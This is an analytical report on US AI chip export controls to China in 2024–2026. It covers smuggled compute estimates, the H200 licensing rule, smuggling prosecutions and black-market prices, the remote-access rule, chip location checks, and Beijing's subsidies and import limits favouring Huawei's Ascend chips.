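Smuggled compute tripled between 2024 and 2025 in Epoch's median estimates, but the number of chips grew much less:

| | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 169,000 | 280,000 | 1.7 times |
| H100e per chip | 0.94 | 1.71 | 1.8 times |
| H100e | 159,000 | 480,000 | 3.0 times |

Smuggled compute grew by 321,000 H100e, but it would have grown by about 104,000 if the mix of chips had stayed the same as in 2024. The other two thirds of the increase came from Blackwells replacing H100s and older chips, so the tripling of smuggled compute does not measure how strongly smugglers reacted to the H20 ban.

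Each new generation of smuggled servers holds more compute. A server with eight H100s counts as 8 H100 equivalents (H100e), while one with eight B300s counts as 20. If smugglers switched from H100 to B300 servers and shipped the same number, customs officers would have to stop 60% of them to keep the amount of smuggled compute constant.

### The H200 rule of January 2026

On January 15, 2026, the US loosened its controls by agreeing to consider licenses for the H200 case by case. The rule in the Federal Register covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 qualifies with a TPP of 15,832, but the B300 does not because its TPP is about 60,000.

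An exporter has to meet these conditions, among others:

- The chip was already on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule.
- Exports don't delay orders from American customers or take foundry capacity away from chips for them.
- Total shipments of the chip to China and Macau stay at or below 50% of shipments to customers for use in the United States.
- An independent American laboratory tests samples from each shipment in the United States.
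- The Chinese buyer screens its own customers and prevents unauthorized remote use.
- The exporter lists remote users from China and several other countries, including Russia and Iran's ally Venezuela.

Under the rule, BIS still presumes that it will deny licenses for shipments to China from other countries and for shipments to Chinese companies' data centers outside China. A Chinese company could therefore apply to import H200s into China, but would normally be refused the same chips for a subsidiary in Malaysia.

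The volume cap was probably not the reason sales were low. Under the cap, Nvidia would have needed to ship 960,000 H200s to American customers to sell the 480,000 in Grunewald's forecast. Its actual licensed sales of 80,000 to 150,000 required only 160,000 to 300,000 American shipments. *Nvidia Finally Breaks Back Into The Chinese Market, But There's A Catch* (Fadilpasic, 2026) described the first shipments as small and tightly controlled. Beijing's import limits held back many of the rest.

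Black-market prices kept rising after the rule. In June, *China Fails To Stop Tech Firms From Using NVIDIA Chips* (2026) still reported that Blackwells sold for twice their normal price. This is consistent with the model, because permission to sell chips doesn't help buyers until the chips arrive. But it is a weak test, because an H200 is an imperfect substitute for a B300.

Allowing licensed H200s into China in practice would probably affect smuggling of H200s much more than smuggling of Blackwells. In October, sellers were asking $112,000 for a smuggled H200 as part of a server, over four times the price of a licensed chip. If 600,000 licensed H200s reached Chinese companies, few would pay that much. Smugglers could still sell Blackwell chips such as the B300 to developers who wanted the latest hardware.

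Loosening can also make enforcement harder. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* argues that the H200 policy creates ambiguity while giving China more high-end chips. Before the policy, an H200 in a Chinese data center was almost certainly there illegally, but now an investigator has to find out whether it was exported under a license.

### The prosecutions of 2026

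American prosecutors charged Supermicro's co-founder and two others in March 2026, Taiwan charged nine people in August, and a further American case followed around October. If these cases frightened smugglers or closed their supply lines, prices should have risen. They did:

| Date | Asking price for a B300 server | Recent events |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | $570,000 | |
| April 2026 | $1 million | Supermicro arrests |
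| Mid-2026 | $1.1 million | |
| Late September 2026 | $2 million | Charges in Taiwan |
| November 9, 2026 | $2.8 million | Nvidia limits Chinese cloud customers |
| November 25, 2026 | $3.0 to $3.4 million | US rule on remote access |

The Washington Post reported the September and late-November prices. Ferreira (2026), in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, calculates a markup of five to six times over American prices, compared with the 50% to 100% that Epoch AI considered typical through 2025.

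Prosecutions are only one possible cause of the price rise. Chinese demand for compute also grew during the year, and most of the expected H200s did not arrive. The reported figures are also asking prices, and the one public contract from October shows a much lower price for H200 cards. Sales volumes would help to identify the cause, because smugglers should be selling fewer servers if prosecutions caused most of the rise and more if growing demand did. Epoch AI thought in April that the disruption of several large operations might reduce smuggling, but no estimate for 2026 has followed.

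### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Chinese companies were losing access to foreign clouds before the US government acted. Downing reported on November 9 that Nvidia required its cloud partners to have at least 51% non-Chinese customers. If the quota applies to capacity, a provider with 10,000 chips could rent no more than 4,900 to Chinese companies. Most of the rise in black-market prices also came before the US rule took effect on November 19. The B300 price rose between 7% and 21% from November 9 to November 25, after increasing almost fivefold over the previous year.

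In the clearest reaction to the rule, Moonshot AI scrapped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center the week the rule was announced, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. That money would pay for about 1,900 Blackwells, or 4,700 H100e, at the price per chip in Tencent's Japanese contract. A cluster of that size could finish the earlier example run of 3.6 × 10^25 operations in about 134 days.

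Moonshot had been looking for alternatives before the rule. *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* (Hess, 2026) reported its approaches to European providers on November 6, when US law still allowed such rentals. The company mainly wanted inference capacity but also asked about training clusters, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*. The new rule applies worldwide, so moving from Indonesia to Europe would not remove the need for a license.

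Renting inside China could replace only a small part of the Indonesian cluster. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) cites Bloomberg's report of a contract for 32 servers, which Moonshot disputes. The servers would hold 256 chips, or 640 H100e, and would take 2.7 years to complete the same training run.

Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to compute abroad, according to unnamed sources cited in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026). If the time between releases depends only on compute, this implies that Moonshot gets about half of its usable compute abroad. On the same assumption, losing the 36% of China's compute that ChinaTalk attributes to remote access would lengthen the gap by about 56%. Developers can shorten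 the delay by using their remaining chips more efficiently or putting less compute into each model.

*TSMC and Samsung restrict chips to China; Moonshot cancels US$ 150 million* (2026), from the minor technology site Radar Digital, reports that Tencent expects a delay to its Hunyuan models and that Alibaba is using more of its own chips. Alibaba's chips can't fill a gap of this size soon, since all those ChinaTalk had counted by April come to 70,500 H100e, less than a tenth of the rented compute removed in the worked case. Radar Digital also reports that TSMC and Samsung suspended supplies to China after the rule. If so, some Chinese chip designers lost foreign manufacturing just as their customers needed more chips.

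Nvidia's response went further than the rule requires. Dell and Supermicro told buyers in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia that Nvidia would not let their orders ship, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia reportedly blocks AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia* (2026). Some bankers then stopped issuing about $500 million in credit for Aolani's project for ByteDance, which may now drop the plan. That sum would have financed about 16,000 H100e at the Nusajaya campus's unit cost. TechSpot's sources did not know whether the halt was temporary.

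Some of the chips are already moving to other customers. *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) relays CNBC's report that sellers were offering thousands of B300s meant for data centers serving Chinese companies. Jack Duhamel, president of the marketplace GPU Mart, attributed the surge directly to the rule, and one seller had told his company the same. Asian data centers were also offering spare capacity to American customers, and rental prices had dipped.

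China loses access to this compute, but users elsewhere can still use it. The amount so far is small. Between 2,000 and 9,000 B300s would equal 5,000 to 22,500 H100e, or about 0.5% to 2% of ChinaTalk's estimate for remote access. Most existing rentals can continue until the grace period ends on February 17, 2027, so the main effect on capacity is yet to come.

### Does closing the cloud route reward smuggling?

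One argument against the rule is that it pushes customers from a visible, legal market into an illegal one. A Chinese company that once had a legal way to use a B300 now faces restrictions on both buying the chip and large rentals, so smuggled servers become relatively more attractive.

The price gap gives smugglers a strong incentive. If the American price was also around $550,000 in April, a smuggler's gross margin per server rose from about $450,000 then to $2.65 million in late November. The rule may also have made some servers easier to buy, because a company with B300s that it can no longer use for Chinese customers wants to sell them quickly, and some of those chips are already close to China.

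But the rule also makes smuggling harder. Smugglers have relied on companies in Southeast Asia that claim to need servers for their own data centers. Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to most such companies, and Nvidia's shipping halt stops even legitimate orders. Morrison Foerster notes that the remote-access requirement still applies to chips built into foreign-made products, so assembling the server elsewhere doesn't avoid it.

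Resold B300s could increase smuggling in the short run. Over a year or more, the loss of new servers in the main transit countries probably outweighs that increase, unless smugglers find equally good routes through countries without the new license requirement. Smuggling would have to grow by 821,000 H100e a year, to about three times its assumed starting flow, to cancel the loss in the worked case within a year.

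### Enforcement capacity

Export controls reduce compute only as far as governments enforce them. Shalev writes in a newsletter that the Commerce Department moved export-control agents onto Secretary Howard Lutnick's security detail. The report is uncorroborated, but the concern is real because investigating front companies takes a lot of staff time. If fewer agents were available, smugglers could expect to operate longer before getting caught.

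Licensing also takes staff. One cloud executive told the Financial Times that the 90-day clock was running and nobody knew how to apply for the new license. If BIS processes applications slowly, cautious providers will drop their Chinese customers even where it might have approved the arrangement. Less cautious providers may keep theirs and bet that BIS won't punish them. Weak administration can therefore make the rule stricter for large companies such as Oracle and looser for small neoclouds.

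Companies do much of the enforcement themselves, and Nvidia's decisions can matter more than the number of federal agents. Nvidia removed capacity faster by stopping shipments to four countries than BIS could have through individual cases. It could restore much of that capacity just as quickly once it works out how to comply.

### What chip location checks would change

A location check would show whether a chip is still in the country to which its maker sold it. A trusted server sends the chip a random message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. The time this takes sets a limit on the distance:

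maximum distance = round-trip time × signal speed ÷ 2

Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200,000 km a second, so each millisecond of round-trip delay allows a distance of at most 100 km. A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 2 milliseconds must therefore be within 200 km, which fits Johor but rules out Shenzhen. A smuggler can delay a reply but can't make it arrive sooner than this limit allows. Timing replies can't distinguish Shenzhen from Hong Kong, but US export rules treat both as part of China.

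The main benefit would be earlier detection. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that $510 million worth of servers, out of $2.5 billion in sales, reached China in two months. If missing replies had exposed the scheme after two months at that pace, the smugglers would have moved only about a fifth of the total. Dummy servers might fool a visiting auditor, but they couldn't produce the right signatures.

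Location checks have clear limits:

- They don't work on chips without the necessary hardware or software, which could include many of those already sold.
- A buyer can keep a chip offline. The missing reply is suspicious, but someone still has to investigate it.
- They show where a chip is, not who uses it, so they don't detect a Chinese company renting through a front company.

The effect of location checks therefore depends on whether buyers can still rent compute abroad. If renting were legal and plentiful, the checks would mostly move buyers from smuggled chips to rented ones, and China would lose little compute. If the US also closed most remote access, those buyers would have few alternatives. In the middle case, preventing the extra smuggling would reduce the share replaced from 36% to 12%. Effective checks could also reduce the 400,000 H100e a year that smugglers were assumed to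 bring in already.

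## Why would a state pay for dearer domestic chips?

A company usually wants the best chips it can get now, while a state may accept worse ones if no foreign government can cut off their supply. For running models, a Huawei Ascend 910C costs about $3,000 more per H100e-year than an Nvidia B300 would at the US price. Paying the extra makes sense if China expects to lose its foreign supply more than about once in eight years, and since October 2022 the United States has closed a legal source of compute roughly once a year. It is less clear whether US restrictions have sped up Chinese chipmaking. They have probably helped Chinese toolmakers and Huawei's software, but Huawei's output has depended more on its supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) than on demand.

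### Why companies don't pay for it themselves

In *China's AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips*, Bajarin (2026) describes China's goal as keeping its AI running even if it loses access to foreign suppliers. To achieve this, Bajarin expects China to accept higher power use and weaker chips, and to build capacity before it looks profitable.

A company only partly shares this interest. If ByteDance orders Ascends, it pays to adapt its own software, but its competitors also benefit from the order because Huawei's suppliers improve with practice. If the memory maker CXMT doubled its low HBM3E yield, it would get twice as much memory from the same wafers, and every buyer of Ascends would gain. Ordering early also doesn't guarantee a company more chips in a crisis, since Huawei could sell them to someone else.

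The state also wants chips it can trust in sensitive systems. Bloomberg's *China preparing US$295 bil plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* reports that nine types of Chinese AI chip passed a government security review in May 2026, making wider use possible in sectors with stricter security requirements. Public institutions don't always share this preference. *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite U.S. blacklist, records show* (2026) describes an October purchase by a university with close ties to the army, apparently the Northwestern Polytechnical contract for two cards.

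### The insurance premium

Suppose a buyer can either rely on foreign chips, and pay black-market prices in any year when it loses them, or use Chinese chips throughout. The two choices cost the same on average when

yearly probability of a cutoff = (Chinese cost − foreign cost) ÷ (black-market cost − foreign cost)

If the real probability is higher than this, Chinese chips are the cheaper choice.

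By the earlier estimates, a 910C costs $10,260 per H100e-year for running models and about $17,400 for training. On the same assumptions, a B300 bought at the US price of $40,000 would cost $7,250 per H100e-year, and a licensed H200 costs $10,510. A smuggled B300 cost about $50,000 per H100e-year in late November.

| Foreign chip | Use | Extra cost of a 910C per H100e-year | Break-even probability | Break-even if the cutoff includes HBM |
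|---|---|---|---|---|
| B300 at the US price | Running models | $3,010 | 7% | 12% |
| B300 at the US price | Training | $10,150 | 24% | 35% |
| Licensed H200 | Running models | None | Always worth it | Always worth it |
| Licensed H200 | Training | $6,890 | 17% | 27% |

The last column is more realistic, because many Chinese chips contain foreign memory. Epoch AI forecasts that chips without foreign HBM will provide about 57% of Huawei's compute in 2026. Under the column's assumptions, buyers still get that share after a cutoff and have to find the rest on the black market.

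The United States restricted the A100 in October 2022, the A800 and H800 a year later, the H20 in April 2025 and large foreign rentals in November 2026. That is four restrictions in just over four years, a much higher rate than any in the table. But Nvidia offered a weaker replacement within months of the first two, and chips already in China kept working. Beijing is also responsible for part of the black-market price, because it has kept most licensed H200s out of the country. On the other hand, smugglers probably couldn't supply the whole country even at $50,000 per H100e-year, so a complete cutoff would cost more than the formula assumes.

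Insurance can't be Beijing's only motive. A government that cared only about having enough compute in a crisis would let companies import as many H200s as possible before the next ban. Beijing has instead limited these imports, which suggests that it wants to keep customers for Chinese chipmakers, distrusts American chips, or both.

### Import limits and exceptions

By October 2025, Chinese regulators had banned purchases of the H20 and the RTX Pro 6000D, two chips that Nvidia had weakened for China, according to IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025). When the US approved the H200 in early 2026, China restricted purchases of that chip too. *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) calls the result an unusual stand-off.

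Beijing relaxed the restriction slightly in July, telling Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy some H200s if they explained why a Chinese chip would not do. Feng cites analysts who see this as a way to "temporarily ease the frontier training bottleneck" while Chinese chipmakers catch up. The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026) reports that companies also had to state how many chips they wanted, and that the total might stay below 200,000.

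Chinese companies had asked for more than twice that number, according to *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban* (Zafar, 2026). Beijing was therefore prepared to refuse at least 200,000 H200s that its companies wanted. That much compute is worth $3.3 billion a year at the April price for renting a B300 server inside China, about $16,300 per H100e-year. This loss is also part of the insurance premium, though it doesn't appear in a state budget.

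Deliveries were smaller still, at about 10,000 H200s each for ByteDance and Tencent by mid-August. Regulators told companies that they could ship chips to Hong Kong, which is outside the mainland's customs border, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). If companies can find enough data center space there, their mainland engineers can use the chips remotely, and the limits restrict them less than the import numbers suggest. But the large stock of H200s reportedly held there suggests that many were not yet in use.

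Companies have also worked around the policy by renting compute abroad and ordering Nvidia's compliant RTX Pro cards. DeepSeek may buy both American and Chinese chips. Beijing planned to let DeepSeek and other companies buy H200s, and DeepSeek reportedly plans to install 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia, according to *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (Hart, 2026). Those 950DTs equal about 82,000 H100s and would cost $6 billion at September prices. DeepSeek will probably wait some time for them, because they are half of what Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

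### State data centers and the plan for 2030

In June 2026 Bloomberg reported that China's government was drafting a plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) on data centers over five years. State companies such as China Mobile would run most of them, and at least 80% of the technology, including AI chips, would come from Chinese suppliers. Government bonds and state investment funds would provide most of the money. The plan was at an early stage and did not include spending by private companies such as Alibaba.

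Chinese officials had already projected about 2 trillion yuan of investment in January 2025, according to Trivium China's *China's USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026). The sum is small by American standards. It comes to roughly $60 billion a year, while the largest US cloud companies were due to invest $760 billion in 2026 alone.

It would still be a lot of money for Chinese chipmakers. If half of it went on AI chips and 80% of those were Chinese, the state would spend about $24 billion a year on Chinese AI chips. At the September price of a 910C, that would buy 1.1 million H100e a year, which is more than Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, so state orders alone could take Huawei's entire output.

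In September the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published its five-year plan for the information and communications industry, *信息通信行业发展“十五五”规划* (2026). The plan sets a target of raising China's AI computing capacity from 1,590 exaflops (10^18 operations a second) at the end of 2025 to 9,800 in 2030. It also calls for more effort to adapt computing facilities to Chinese chips, but sets no quota for using those chips. The plan doesn't specify the bit length for its target, which could mean 5 million H100e at 8 bits or 9.9 million at 16 bits.

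Capacity reached 2,185 exaflops at the end of June 2026, 177% more than a year earlier, according to TechNode's *China targets 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity by 2030* (2026). Reaching the target by the end of 2030 requires growth of only about 40% a year. But the official figures imply that growth has already slowed, from about 800 exaflops added in the second half of 2025 to 595 in the first half of 2026, when Beijing was keeping out both the H20 and the H200. The import limits and the memory shortage may have contributed to the slowdown.

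Hart describes the target as backed by $532 billion of planned investment. That figure, 3.8 trillion yuan in the plan, covers all information infrastructure, including mobile networks and fiber. It is only 0.1 trillion yuan more than the total for 2021 to 2025, so it doesn't show a surge in AI spending.

### Subsidies and chip funds

Local governments also subsidize computing. 张 and 徐 (2026) report that the city of Jiujiang subsidizes computing, rewards electricity use, and has a 2 billion yuan fund that had paid out 1.085 billion yuan, mainly for power and computing infrastructure. As described, these payments make computing cheaper in general and don't specifically reward the use of Chinese chips.

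Cheap electricity helps Ascends most because they use more of it. At 1.9 kilowatts per H100e and 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a 910C uses about $1,660 of electricity per H100e-year. Free electricity would therefore cover just over half of the chip's $3,010 cost disadvantage against a B300.

The largest sums go to factories. The third phase of the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund (the Big Fund) started in May 2024 and has 344 billion yuan ($47 billion). Patel and colleagues report that it put $2 billion into CXMT. *Innovation under Pressure* (2026), an *American Affairs* article, describes the fund's payments as slow because officials have been cautious since earlier corruption scandals. In late 2025 the government added a venture capital fund that may eventually raise up to 1 trillion yuan ($144 billion) for semiconductors, AI and other "hard tech," with a horizon of 15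 to 20 years.

The officials in charge disagree on how much should go to Huawei. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's main planning agency, wants Huawei to lead the industry. The industry ministry, which oversees the Big Fund, supports a wider range of companies and worries that Huawei has too much influence.

This spending is part of the premium too. If the whole Big Fund phase went to AI chips over five years, and China made an average of 1 million H100e a year in that time, the spending would add $9,400 to the cost of each H100e, or $2,350 a year over four years of use. The break-even probability for running models would then rise from 12% to 20%, still well below the rate of past closures. The real addition is smaller because the fund also supports many other kinds of chips.

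### What a 90% market share measures

In August 2026 TrendForce forecast that domestic products would take nearly 90% of China's high-end AI chip market that year. It credited government encouragement of Chinese chips and called H200 shipments "highly uncertain." Nvidia's accounts are consistent with this forecast. IFP puts China's share of Nvidia's revenue at 26% before the 2022 controls. In the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, licensed sales of $2.4 billion were about 2% of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in data center revenue. Nvidia assumed no such revenue from China in its forecast for the following quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

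Huawei can have a high market share even if China doesn't have enough chips. Its forecast output for 2026 is about 90% of the combined compute of its own chips and licensed H200s, leaving out smaller Chinese makers. If Beijing also admitted the 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong, that share would fall below 60%, even though Huawei would have made just as many chips and Chinese companies would have far more compute. The 90% share is therefore partly a result of the import limits. It also excludes the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which made up more than a third of their compute in April.

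### The case for selling

Nvidia's founder, Jensen Huang, has argued that sales to China preserve American leadership and keep Chinese customers reliant on US technology. Huang has since stepped down as chief executive, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026).

Part of the argument is that buying domestic chips funds domestic chipmakers. China's 1.5 million H20s cost about $17 billion at $11,500 each. Hart reports that TrendForce expects Huawei's AI chip revenue to grow by 60% to $12 billion in 2026, which implies about $7.5 billion in 2025. Even half of what China spent on H20s would have given Huawei much more to invest in new chips and factories.

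Software may matter more in the long run. Developers who switch from Nvidia chips to Huawei's Ascends stop helping improve Nvidia's CUDA software and start finding the faults in Huawei's equivalent, CANN. A company that has paid for the switch also has less reason to go back when Nvidia chips become available again.

*Innovation under Pressure* makes a similar case about chipmaking tools. It argues that Chinese factories would have stayed reluctant to use inferior Chinese tools if they could have kept buying the best foreign ones, and that the October 2022 controls were "rocket fuel" for Chinese toolmakers. It predicts that by 2028 every new Chinese chip factory will probably be able to run with half of its tools made in China, a share that would have seemed impossible in 2022. CXMT has had no access to American tools since January 2025 and has become an important test site for Chinese ones.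 But this is mainly an argument against restricting tools, and the United States could keep those restrictions while selling China as many H200s as it wants.

### The case for denial

IFP argues that foreign sales can't take much business from Huawei, for two reasons. Huawei can't make enough chips to meet demand, because controls on tools and memory limit its production. Beijing can also create customers for Huawei by keeping American chips out of important sectors.

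Patel and colleagues support the claim about production, since they expected Huawei to have far more dies than memory in 2026. They also note that in trade talks Beijing asked Washington to relax the controls on HBM, but didn't ask for more access to TSMC or to lithography machines. Beijing would have had little reason to make memory its priority if it thought its chipmakers mainly lacked customers.

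Denying China chips also directly limits how much compute it gets. IFP considered what would happen if Nvidia sold China the B30A, a half-size version of the B300, in 2026. Without exports or smuggling, the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China that year. If China's share of Nvidia's sales returned to its pre-2022 level, the ratio would fall to four.

### Testing both against 2022 to 2026

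| Period | Foreign chips on offer | What Huawei did |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2022 to October 2023 | A800 and H800 | Began buying chipmaking tools on a large scale |
| February 2024 to April 2025 | H20 | Shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024 and became the world's fourth-largest buyer of chipmaking tools |
| April to December 2025 | H20, until the US and then Beijing blocked it | Shipped 805,000 Ascends in the whole of 2025 |
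| 2026 | H200, mostly kept out by Beijing | On course for 1.5 million Ascends, according to Epoch AI |

Huawei expanded quickly while foreign chips were available in China. Patel and colleagues estimate that its factory network spent $7.3 billion on tools in 2024, 27% more than in 2023 and up from almost nothing in 2022. That is about equal to its AI chip revenue for 2025, so most of the money must have come from other businesses, investors or the state. This investment would have continued even if Nvidia had sold more H20s.

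The H20 ban of April 2025 doesn't seem to have raised output much either, because memory already limited Huawei's production that year. Even if buyers who lost the H20 offered more for Ascend chips, Huawei didn't have the memory to make many more of them.

Some forecasts behind the case for denial have also been wrong. IFP expected Beijing's import restrictions to be short-lived or limited because Huawei couldn't meet demand. More than a year later, Beijing was still holding back most H200s, so it was willing to accept a shortage for longer than IFP had thought. Patel and colleagues expected Ascend production to fall in 2026 without smuggled memory. They were roughly right about how many chips Chinese HBM could support, but they considered slower kinds of memory unsuitable for the best models and for large-scale inference. Half of the Ascends in Epoch AI's forecast are 950PRs, which use such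 memory, and customers paid a third more for them in September than in January. The HBM controls probably led Huawei to design a chip it would otherwise have had less reason to make.

The evidence on software fits Huang's argument better. DeepSeek failed to train a model on Ascends in 2025, but Meituan said in 2026 that it had trained a large one entirely on Chinese chips. Pressure to use Chinese chips can explain that progress, while memory supply can't. Since autumn 2025, much of that pressure has come from Beijing's own restrictions, which US sales would not remove.

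None of these periods fully tests Huang's argument, because the United States never offered China its best chips without limits after October 2022. Huawei may have started its factory program because of the first controls, imposed that month, but renewed sales would not simply reverse the effect. In the insurance formula, an offer of H200s weakens the case for Chinese chips only if it makes a future cutoff less likely, and Washington has changed its rules too often since 2022 for a Chinese planner to expect any permission to last.

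Even if Nvidia's sales had destroyed Huawei's chip business, China would have had more compute in the short run. By IFP's figures, a return to Nvidia's earlier share would have given China about 1.1 million B300-equivalents in 2026, nearly seven times the 167,000 that IFP expected from all Chinese makers. Epoch AI's later forecast for Huawei is higher, but still at most about 350,000. To make up for that difference, denying China Nvidia's chips would have to speed up Chinese production enormously in later years.

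Sales on that scale were unlikely in 2026, because Washington licensed only the older H200 and Beijing limited even that. The 200,000 H200s Beijing considered admitting in July equal 23% of Huawei's forecast output for the year and 7% of the compute that ChinaTalk estimated Chinese companies could use. That many H200s would take few customers from Huawei and do little to close China's gap with the United States.
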